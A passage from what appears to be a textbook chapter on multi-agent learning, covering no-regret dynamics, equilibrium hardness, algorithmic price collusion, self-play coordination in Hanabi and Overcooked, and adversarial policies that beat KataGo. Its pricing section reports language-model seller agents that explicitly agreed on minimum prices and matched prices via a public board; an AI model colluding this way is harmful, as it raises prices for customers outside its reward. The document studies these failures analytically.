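Here $a^t$ is the joint action in round $t$ and $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. A learning method is "no-regret" if $R_i(T)/T$ falls to zero or below as $T$ grows, whatever the other players do.

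The gradient steps from matching pennies qualify if the step size suits the number of rounds. Compare the first player with a fixed alternative $x^*$. In one round the alternative would have earned $4y(x^*-x)$ more. Expanding $(x'-x^*)^2$ shows that

$$4y(x^*-x)\le\frac{(x-x^*)^2-(x'-x^*)^2}{2\eta}+8\eta y^2$$

The fractions telescope to at most $1/(2\eta)$ when summed over all rounds, and the last term adds at most $2\eta$ per round because $y^2\le 1/4$. With $\eta=0.005$ and 10,000 rounds, total regret is at most 200, or 0.02 per round. These are the same learners that reach the edges after about 8,000 rounds, so they have low regret even as they move ever further from the equilibrium.

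The matching solution concept is the coarse correlated equilibrium. It is a probability distribution $\mu$ over joint actions such that no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action $a_i'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[u_i(a)]\ge\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})]\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a_i'$$

In this kind of equilibrium, unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the players' actions may be correlated. A traffic light that lets each car go half the time produces such an equilibrium at the junction described earlier. Each car averages 0.5, while a car that always went would average −49.5.

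No-regret learning reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium almost by definition. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of play over $T$ rounds, with each round equally likely. The most that player $i$ could gain by committing to one action is exactly that player's average regret, $R_i(T)/T$. If every player's average regret is at most 0.02, $\mu$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within 0.02. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average policy is also close to a Nash equilibrium policy.

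Hart and Mas-Colell remark that, oddly, players who learn separately can reach a correlated equilibrium but can't be sure of reaching a Nash equilibrium, which involves no coordination. They explain that coordination has to come from either the learning process or the equilibrium concept.

### Optimistic updates

In zero-sum games a small change to the learning rule makes play itself converge. Each player responds to a forecast of its opponent's next policy, which it gets by assuming that the last change will repeat. The forecast of $y$ is $y_t+(y_t-y_{t-1})$, so the updates become

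$$x_{t+1}=x_t+4\eta(2y_t-y_{t-1}),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-4\eta(2x_t-x_{t-1})$$

Researchers call these updates optimistic, but they are unrelated to the hopeful value estimates that helped in the climbing game. Ordinary gradient players respond to where the opponent was, and this lag pushes them outwards. The forecast slightly overcorrects for the lag. With $\eta=0.05$, the squared distance soon shrinks by about 4% per step, and the distance falls to a fifth of its starting value in about 78 steps, roughly as fast as it grew before. With a step size above about 0.14, the spiral turns outwards again.

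Milionis and colleagues list this method among several that provably converge in zero-sum games. They also describe the hope it raised that some simple method might reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, but their own theorem rules this out. Many safety problems are not zero-sum, such as two cars meeting at a junction, where both lose if they crash.

### Games with many states

In a Markov game, what agents can learn depends on the kind of policy they can use. A stationary policy has the same action probabilities whenever a state recurs. This is the easiest kind to test before release, because a tester can check it state by state. A time-dependent policy can also vary with the step number, and a history-dependent policy can vary with everything that has happened so far.

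A single agent needs only a stationary policy, and efficient algorithms can find a near-optimal one. For several agents, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) prove in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns, a fixed discount factor and a fixed margin of error. A learning algorithm can't avoid this hardness, because anyone could then compute the equilibrium by simulating the learners.

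In turn-based Markov games, only one player acts at a time, so correlation has no benefit and coarse correlated equilibria are as hard to find as Nash equilibria. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is hard even without turn-taking. It is still PPAD-hard with two actions per player in games where both players affect the rewards but only one of them affects the next state.

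Time-dependent and history-dependent policies are more tractable. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that learns time-dependent policies and needs data only in proportion to the number of agents. The agents can run it separately, provided they share a source of random numbers. V-learning, another such method, produces history-dependent policies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that the data V-learning needs scales with the largest number of actions any one agent has, so for $N$ agents with ten actions each, it scales with 10 rather than $10^N$. The drawback of both methods is that the joint policy is harder to inspect and may stop being an equilibrium if the agents lose their common clock or random numbers.

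All these hardness results concern worst cases and depend on unproven assumptions. Those assumptions need checking, because a well-known one of this type, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was shown to be false in October 2026. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a computer-checked proof. OpenAI also refuted it, with an algorithm whose running time Aaronson (2026) gives as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$.

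None of the results above uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They assume that PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and the new algorithms for 3-SAT are far slower than polynomial. Daskalakis and colleagues and Farina and colleagues need a further conjecture, called PCP for PPAD, when the margin of error is fixed and the equilibrium condition has to hold only on average over starting states. This conjecture concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and it doesn't depend on the hypothesis either.

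Some related results do lose their basis. *Approximating the Best Nash Equilibrium in $n^{o(\log n)}$-Time Breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis* shows that an algorithm that fast would break the hypothesis, which is no longer a reason to rule one out. Nobody can find equilibria faster in practice as a result. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

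### What convergence is worth for safety

Even if learning converges, the stable joint policy can be harmful, as with the pricing algorithms in the next section. If only the average converges, the guarantee is weaker still. At the junction, the worst Nash equilibrium has one crash in 10,201 meetings, but a coarse correlated equilibrium can have one in 201. In that equilibrium, both cars go with probability 1/201, and each car goes alone with probability 100/201. Each car then averages 0. Always waiting would also give 0, and always going would give far less, so neither car has any regret. The no-regret guarantee therefore permits about fifty times as many crashes as the worst Nash equilibrium.

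A coarse correlated equilibrium can also include dominated actions, which are worse for the agent than some alternative whatever the others do. Imagine two robots that carry a long shelf together and earn 1 each if they choose the same aisle, and nothing otherwise. A robot can also take the left aisle with its warning light off, for which the designers fine it 0.1. This action is dominated, because the robot would always earn more by taking the left aisle with its light on. Suppose that both robots go left with their lights off on half the trips and right with their lights on for the other half. Each earns 0.95 on average. A robot that switched to any single fixed action would match its partner only half the time and earn at most 0.5 on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the robots take the fined action on half their trips.

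Some algorithms do better than the guarantee. One that favors actions by the total payoff each would have earned so far will drop the unlit option, which falls 0.1 further behind on every trip. A stricter concept, the correlated equilibrium, also rules out the unlit option. It requires that no robot could gain by changing its action only on the trips where it took a given action, and here a robot would gain 0.1 on each left-hand trip by switching the light on. Hart and Mas-Colell cite several uncoupled methods that reach correlated equilibria, so a designer can get this protection. It wouldn't prevent the crashes at the junction, though, because the distribution that produces them is also a correlated equilibrium.

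Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that average play can converge while play from one round to the next diverges, cycles or is formally chaotic. In the cycles that Mazumdar and colleagues found, even average play was not an equilibrium.

The first player in matching pennies could be a guard who covers one of two doors, and the second an intruder who tries one. With $\eta=0.05$, their strategies end up circling near the edges of the strategy space. Over a full cycle of about 32 rounds, the guard covers each door half the time, as in the equilibrium. But for about seven consecutive rounds in each cycle, the guard covers the front door with probability 10% or less. A different intruder who has watched the pattern can try that door then and get in at least nine times in ten, even though the guard's average coverage still looks correct.

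## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Learning agents can also settle on a stable outcome that suits all of them but harms people outside the game. The best-studied case is pricing software. In 2015, more than a third of the sellers in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon products had automated their pricing, according to figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The paper tests whether such programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to and without exchanging messages.

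### Two sellers in a simulated market

Two Q-learning programs sell similar products that cost 1 each to supply. In every period both set a price at the same moment, and seller $i$ sells

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

Here 2 is the quality of each product, 0.25 sets how readily customers switch, and the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. Each seller's reward is its profit, $(p_i-1)q_i$. If the sellers met only once, both would charge 1.47 in the Nash equilibrium and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.93 and earn 0.338 on each. The programs choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

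Each program's state is the pair of prices from the previous period. There are 225 possible states, and each program's table has 3,375 entries. The programs are independent learners, and each updates its table with the Q-learning rule from the first section, using $\gamma=0.95$ and, in the main experiment, $\alpha=0.15$. In period $t$, each program picks a random price with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ and otherwise picks the price with the highest entry for the current state. With $\beta=4\times10^{-6}$, about two-thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 periods, and about one in fifty after a million.

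No theorem guarantees that such a pair will settle, for the reasons matching pennies illustrates. But nearly all pairs did, meaning that neither policy changed for 100,000 periods in a row. This took between 400,000 and several million periods.

Calvano and colleagues measure the result by the profit gain,

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller after learning, $\pi^N$ the profit at the one-period equilibrium and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. Competition gives 0 and a perfect cartel gives 1. Over 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, $\Delta$ averaged 85%, which means each seller earned about 0.320, or 44% more than under competition. Across 10,000 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ it ranged from 70% to 90%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, though part of that drop came from larger tables that the programs had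 explored less thoroughly. With more exploration, three sellers got close to 75%.

### What happens after a price cut

Many sessions ended with both sellers at about 1.78, where each earns 0.323 per period. A seller that cut its price to 1.62 would earn 0.355 in that period, 10% more. To find out why neither seller does this, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period, then let both programs resume their learned policies.

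The rival retaliated in the next period, typically dropping its price to about 1.54 if it had started at 1.78, and the program that had been forced to cut kept its price low too. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut left the program that made it worse off in more than 95% of cases, and reduced its discounted profit by 3–4% on average when the starting price was 1.78. After a small cut, both programs set prices below the level of that cut, which would not happen if prices were merely drifting back to their resting point.

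A version with only two prices shows why retaliation keeps prices up. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduce the choice to the competitive price ("low") and the monopoly price ("high"). A seller's profit per period is then:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges high** | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| **Seller charges low** | 0.368 | 0.223 |

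Suppose both sellers follow the rule "charge high if we charged the same price last time, otherwise charge low". A seller that cuts its price gains 0.030 at once. Because the prices now differ, both sellers charge low in the next period, and the seller that cut its price loses 0.115, or 0.109 after discounting. The prices then match again, so both return to the high price. Overall, the seller loses about 0.08 by cutting its price. The sellers don't need to exchange messages, because the rule depends only on last period's prices.

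The rule can't work if the sellers have no memory, because then they can't respond to a price cut. It also can't work if they place little weight on future profits. Calvano and colleagues used both conditions as checks. Without memory, the profit gain was small. With a low weight on future profits ($\gamma=0.35$), it was 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding, because the competitive price isn't exactly on the grid.

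### High prices without punishment

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding and punishing each other. Prices can also stay high because the algorithms never learn that undercutting is profitable. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) produced this result with algorithms that had no memory and were set to maximize only current-period profit, so punishment was impossible. Two firms sold identical goods that cost 2, all customers bought from the cheaper one, and nobody would pay more than 10. The competitive price was 2.03 or 2.13, depending on which of two equilibria the sellers reached. In 100 runs, the median price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06.

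The cause was the way the programs explored. Each kept one value per price and started them all between 10 and 20, above any profit it could earn. Each price a program tried therefore earned less than its starting value, so the program moved on to another. Eventually both programs chose the same price and split the market. If the profit from that price was higher than every other value either program held, neither tried another price again. At a price of 8.34, each earned 3.17. Undercutting by one step would have earned about 6.24, but a program's value for that lower price came from earlier periods, when its rival may have charged even less and left it with no sales.

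When the programs instead updated their estimates for all prices after each period, using the profit each price would have earned against the rival's actual price, every run reached a price of 2.13 in about 105 periods. This method requires knowing demand and the rival's price. A much weaker assumption, that raising a price never increases sales, was enough to lower the median price to 2.13 and the highest to 3.84.

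Other researchers blame exploration more generally. *Artificial Intelligence* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) studied programs trained to operate batteries and found that seemingly collusive decisions could come from imperfect exploration. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) adds that more sophisticated algorithms might make markets more competitive.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied by testing both kinds of exploration in a market like Asker's, with a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Sellers without memory reached high prices when they started from inflated values. When they started from neutral values and explored at random, they almost always ended at 1.07, the lowest price on the grid above cost. Sellers with memory and patience that explored at random earned over 80% of monopoly profits. They also punished forced price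 cuts, which the memoryless or short-sighted sellers that started from inflated values did not do.

This answers the objection only in part. In a longer paper, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) added random exploration to the inflated starting values and found that it lowered prices only to a limited extent. They also gave the sellers memory and patience. With these additions, updating all prices at once still kept prices above the competitive level, as one would expect if the sellers had learned to punish, but prices were lower than with updating one price at a time. They conclude that a significant part of the price rise has nothing to do with punishment. Punishment and the updating method can evidently both raise prices in the same market.

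Poor exploration explains the original result less well, because profits in the 2020 experiments tended to be highest when the programs explored a lot and learned slowly. Those programs were also more likely to play best responses to each other.

### Is retaliation proof of collusion?

den Boer and colleagues object to the forced price cut as a test. In their two-price market they could list every equilibrium, and only 43% of 1,000 runs ended in one where the sellers punish cuts, while 53% ended in no equilibrium at all. They also constructed a pair of policies that passes the test without being an equilibrium. If seller 1 cuts its price, both charge low for one period and then return to high, as before. But seller 1 never retaliates against seller 2, which could therefore undercut forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338.

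The counterexample is valid, but it would fail a second test that Calvano and colleagues ran. They calculated the best possible response to each program's final policy, allowing for permanent as well as brief price cuts. In the main experiment, both sellers were playing exact best responses in about half of the sessions, and the average seller could have gained only 0.2% by switching to one. Seller 2 in the counterexample could gain 9%. Den Boer and colleagues dismiss the 0.2% figure because it shows only that the sellers are near some equilibrium, which need not be collusive. But the figure is informative when prices are also high. Undercutting raises a seller's profit in the current period, so if a seller can't profit from doing it repeatedly, the rival's response must remove the gain.

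It is less clear how well the programs distinguish a rival's price cuts from its price increases. Epivent and Lambin found in 2022 that the programs from the original experiment also punish a rival for raising its price, which Calvano and colleagues call puzzling. Sellers that use neural networks instead of tables appear to make the distinction better. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), they lower their prices after a rival's cut and generally do not punish an increase.

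Theory now supports both accounts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can lock in high prices once they stop experimenting, gives a lower bound on the probability that this happens, and classifies one such case as a failure to find profitable undercutting. *Reinforcement learning and collusion* studies actor-critic learners, which train a policy and an estimate of its performance together, and gives conditions under which they learn a punishment scheme with positive probability. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that firms can reach high prices without reinforcement learning or threats, by repeatedly fitting a simple demand model and choosing the best price under it.

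### The problem of training time

A more practical objection is that a firm would go bankrupt, or at least change its software, long before the programs learned to collude. 400,000 periods would take about 1,100 years at one price change per day, and nearly four years at one every five minutes. den Boer and colleagues calculate that with $\gamma=0.95$, all profits after period 165 add less than 0.1% to the total the programs are supposed to maximize. During those 165 periods, the programs choose prices almost entirely at random. They still earn more than competitive sellers, but only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive one. On a grid centered on the competitive price, random pricing earns 22% less than competitive pricing.

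A rival could also choose a different algorithm. den Boer and colleagues matched Q-learning against Exp3, a standard no-regret method, with a discount factor of 0.9999. Profits were scored on a scale like that of $\Delta$, but counted from the start of learning. Two Q-learners scored 0.49 each. When one switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner scored 0.26. So a firm has a good reason not to use Q-learning, the algorithm that most of this literature relies on. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in real pricing.

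Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged the time learning takes as an open issue, but noted that profits rise well before learning ends and that firms could train their programs in simulation first. To test the effect of prior training, they paired trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Prior training therefore helps, although each pair has to find its own way of coordinating. den Boer and colleagues reply that a program can't learn from a simulation what real customers will pay. This seems right for Q-learning, but it is a weak reason for confidence about algorithms that learn faster.

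### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2020) provides the main field evidence. German petrol stations have to report every price change to a public database, and pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. No record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, for example by having better managers, so the researchers used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to isolate the effect of the software.

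Stations with local competitors raised their margins by about 9% on average after adopting pricing algorithms, while stations without local competitors did not. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by about 28% if both had adopted the algorithms and did not rise if only one had. The increase took about a year to appear.

This is what we would expect if the programs gradually learned not to compete. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped isolated stations too. But the study can't identify the mechanism, a limitation Calvano and colleagues note in field studies of this kind. The researchers observed prices but not the programs, so they couldn't force a price cut or inspect a program's policy. They may also have inferred the wrong adoption dates for some stations.

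### Language-model sellers

Language models start with knowledge of markets, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of periods to acquire it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, an agent received the history of prices and profits and its own earlier notes, then set its next price. The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within 300 periods, the agents were pricing above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions substantially affected how high the prices went, though none of the wordings appeared to invite price fixing. The researchers identified the agents' concern about price wars as one cause of the high prices.

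Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a game with newer models and more sellers. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In round 1, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the group had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

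The agreement on minimum prices is direct evidence of collusion. The matching prices on the public board are weaker evidence, because sellers of identical goods would also match to the penny under perfect competition, at a price near cost. Anthropic does not report the price levels or the number of runs. It also did not force a price cut, so it is unknown whether the agents would have punished one. Anthropic attributes the collusion to how similarly its agents behave, a similarity that also appears in its other experiments. If that is the reason, sellers built on different models might find it harder to coordinate.

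Even so, den Boer and colleagues' strongest argument against the Q-learning results doesn't apply to these agents, because three rounds are well within any firm's planning horizon.

### Who pays for the coordination

The Q-learning sellers did well by the standards of the earlier cases. Their policies settled close to an equilibrium, and both earned more than they would have by competing. They solved the kind of coordination problem that the learners in the climbing game failed to solve. But the high prices harm customers, whose losses are not part of either seller's reward.

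Under the demand formula, when both prices rise from 1.47 to 1.78, the share of customers who buy anything falls from 94% to 83%. The two sellers together gain 0.20 per period, while customers lose 0.27 in consumer surplus, which counts both the higher prices and the purchases people give up. Customers lose the same amount whether the sellers learned to punish price cuts or failed to learn to compete, but the remedies differ. Better exploration or updating can correct a failure to learn, but it may make punishment easier to learn. Adding customers' losses to the reward would address both problems, but a firm has no commercial reason to do so.

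Competition law mostly prohibits agreements. In both the United States and the European Union, high prices alone don't prove an agreement, so two firms whose programs separately learn to punish price cuts may well be acting legally. Recent American rules concentrate on software that competitors share. Since January 1, 2026, California has prohibited using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. New York banned landlords from coordinating rents through algorithms in late 2025. Agents that agree on minimum prices in writing, as Anthropic's did, look much more like an ordinary cartel, and the European Commission's 2023 guidelines make a firm responsible for prices set by its algorithm. For the harder case, in which no messages exist, Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities subpoena the programs and test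 them in a simulated market, which they can't do with human managers.

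## Hanabi and Go agents trained with copies of themselves

When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained pricing programs new partners, most of the extra profit disappeared. Agents that learn by self-play, which means training with or against copies of themselves, have the same weakness. Self-play needs no human data, and it has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. But the agent meets only itself in training, so its training score doesn't measure how well it will do with anyone else. Researchers measure that with cross-play, in which agents that trained separately play together.

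### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colors with ranks from 1 to 5, and the players score one point for each card they lay down in order within its color, up to 25 points. On each turn, a player lays down a card, discards a card, or uses one of a limited supply of hints to point out all the cards of one color or rank in another player's hand. The game ends early if the players make three wrong plays.

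Since hints are scarce, good players give them extra meaning by convention. Suppose that in a simplified two-player version of Hanabi, the color named in a hint tells the partner which of five cards to play, with "red" meaning the first card, "blue" the second, and so on. There are 5! = 120 such codes, and each works perfectly if both players use it. If two agents learn their codes separately, the partner plays the intended card only one time in five on average, which is no better than choosing at random.

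Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found arbitrary conventions like these in agents trained with SAD, then the leading learning algorithm for Hanabi. They trained twelve agents, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. An agent averaged 23.97 points when playing with a copy of itself, but only 2.52 when playing with one of the other eleven. One agent gave a certain color hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood it as "play your second".

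### How Other-Play removes the codes

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a smaller game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A self-play agent learns to pull a random one of the nine with the higher reward. Two agents trained separately therefore match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. If both had pulled the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, they would have received 0.9.

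Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest expected return $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$. Other-Play instead maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabeling that leaves the game unchanged, called a symmetry. In the lever game, $\phi$ shuffles the nine equal levers. An agent that always pulls lever 3 now has a partner that pulls each of the nine equally often. If the agent pulls the tenth lever with probability $p$, its expected reward is

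$$0.9\,p^2+\tfrac{1}{9}(1-p)^2$$

This is 0.11 at $p=0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at $p=1$, so the best policy is to pull the tenth lever every time.

Hanabi's symmetries are the 120 ways of swapping the colors. In each training game, each agent receives its own random recoloring, so one agent's red may be the other's blue. A code that gives each color its own meaning then fails during training, so the agents have to find conventions that still work after the recoloring. Hu and colleagues also tested a second aid, training the agent to predict whether each of its own cards is playable.

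| Training method | With a copy | With a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The methods score almost identically when agents play with copies of themselves, so a developer who tested only in self-play could not have told the worst method from the best.

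Other-Play does not remove arbitrary codes that treat all colors alike. One agent, for example, used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card". Other-Play also requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) relaxes this requirement by having agents discover symmetries themselves, and its agents coordinated well using only 11 of them. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer et al., 2026) also gives agents something to coordinate on by encouraging them to focus their visual attention on the same prominent objects, which helped them work with unknown partners.

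### People as partners

Hu and colleagues tested their agents with 20 members of a board game club. Each member played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games, while teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85%. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so good cross-play within one training method didn't carry over to play with people.

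*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) had already reported a similar problem in a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points by making and serving onion soup. The researchers trained some agents by self-play, some in a population whose members trained together, and some with a model of a human player that imitated recordings of people playing together. They paired 60 people with the agents in five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two kinds in the remaining two.

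In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to go round in the same direction. When a person went the other way, the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. Such collisions would be a safety problem with physical robots, and some of the driving policies in the next section also learned by self-play.

Training agents in a population didn't help, probably because the method regularly replaced the weakest agents with altered copies of the strongest, which left little variety. A later method, fictitious co-play, trains each partner separately, keeps copies from early in training as less skilled partners, and then trains the final agent with this fixed pool.

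All those partners still try to maximize the same score, which people may not do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers making tomato soup to onion soup. An agent trained by fictitious co-play added onions anyway, producing mixed soups worth nothing. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained partners to follow deliberately different conventions. In a study with 25 people, its agent was the only one to beat the average score with an expert human partner in the ring-shaped kitchen, though the margin was barely significant (p = 0.045).

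### New partners in new kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested that training one agent in many kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined varied kitchens with varied partners. They trained a pool of partners by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, then trained the final agent with that pool across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating its partner's moves.

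This agent scored higher than five alternatives in tests with 73 people in two kitchens. It had never trained in those kitchens, while four of the alternatives had. Its pool of training partners was the least varied by the paper's measure of how differently the partners acted on average (0.299, compared with 0.309 to 0.429 for the others). Varied kitchens therefore seem to matter, but they are not enough. In a simpler foraging game with new goal locations and new partners, an agent that had trained in varied environments with only itself earned about half as much.

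Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, likewise argue that adding more partners often fails to produce reliable coordination. They block certain states during training so the agent experiences many kinds of imperfect partner without changing the environment itself, and they report gains with human partners too.

Language models now outperform agents with specialized training on several of these tests. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked models to write a policy as program code that would work with unknown partners. Each model had two hours to test its programs and could test them only in self-play. On one layout of a harder version of Overcooked, where partners must form a convention during the game, ordinary self-play agents scored 145 with copies of themselves and −81 with one another.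 Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with copies and 172 with one another. Programs written by different models also worked together.

Shared training data may have helped the models converge on compatible conventions, as shared culture helps people. Memorization probably doesn't explain their success, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard layouts but still beat every specialized method on them. Greater capability alone wasn't enough. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest possible self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores.

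In Hanabi, the best results came from a hybrid method. Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network by self-play while rewarding it for choosing the same actions as a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote by following a guide to human conventions. The network scored 24.28 when playing with itself and 21.75 with bots trained on more than 147,000 games between people. The researchers caution that their tests with bots are not evidence of safe coordination with people in real settings.

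Their results also expose a weakness in the field's usual test, which is cross-play between runs of the same method with different random seeds. This test is a poor substitute for play with people, who use none of these algorithms. A method that keeps agents' choices fairly random during training scored 24.43 in cross-play but only 11.64 with the bots trained on human games. Differences in software probably don't explain the gap. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven implementations of Other-Play in another card game, Yokai. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. The study covers only one game and one method, but it suggests that different seeds are a fair substitute for different developers who use the same algorithm.

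### What self-play should guarantee against an opponent

An agent benefits from an opponent's mistake, but a partner's mistake lowers the reward they share. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, an agent that plans for perfect play expects a reward of 3 and gets 7 when its opponent errs. In the cooperative tree, it expects 8 and gets 1 when its partner errs.

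This is why an exact equilibrium is so valuable in a two-player zero-sum game. Let $u(\pi,\sigma)$ be the first player's expected payoff when it uses policy $\pi$ and its opponent uses $\sigma$. At a Nash equilibrium $(\pi^*,\sigma^*)$ with payoff $v$, the opponent can't gain by switching to another policy. Any gain for the opponent is a loss for the first player, so

$$u(\pi^*,\sigma)\ge v\quad\text{for every } \sigma$$

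The first player therefore gets at least $v$ against any opponent, including one trained to beat it. In Go, if the players choose colors at random, $v$ corresponds to winning half the games.

Separately trained players don't need matching conventions either. If a game has several equilibria, the first player's policy from one guarantees that player at least $v$, and the second player's policy from another holds the first player to at most $v$, so the result is exactly $v$. This isn't true of the lever game, where both players can pull lever 3 or both can pull lever 7 in equilibrium, but they earn nothing if one pulls lever 3 and the other pulls lever 7.

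A trained policy may fall well short of this guarantee. The shortfall, called its exploitability, is the difference between $v$ and its payoff against the best possible opponent:

$$v-\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)$$

Nobody can calculate this exactly for Go, but an opponent that beats the policy shows that the shortfall is at least a certain size.

### The ring that KataGo didn't recognize as vulnerable

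KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attackers could query KataGo's network during training and when planning moves, but could play only legal moves and could not alter what KataGo observed.

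The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this method and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the capture. It lost 97.3% of games to this attacker at 4,096 visits, where it is much stronger than any human, and 72% at ten million visits.

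KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the attacker at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50 if the colors were evenly split. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and the attacker was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot online.

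### Why self-play didn't find the weakness

Idealized forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium in zero-sum games, but real training runs cannot meet the conditions these proofs require. Go has about $10^{172}$ positions, and self-play visits a tiny fraction of them, mostly ones that two strong and similar players would reach. The guarantee also requires good responses to bad opponents, including those who steer the game into positions no sensible player would choose.

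Both copies also have the same blind spots. If neither recognizes that a ring of stones is vulnerable, neither tries to capture one, so the mistake doesn't lose games and training doesn't correct it. The win rate doesn't reveal the problem, because any policy, even a random one, wins half its games against a copy of itself.

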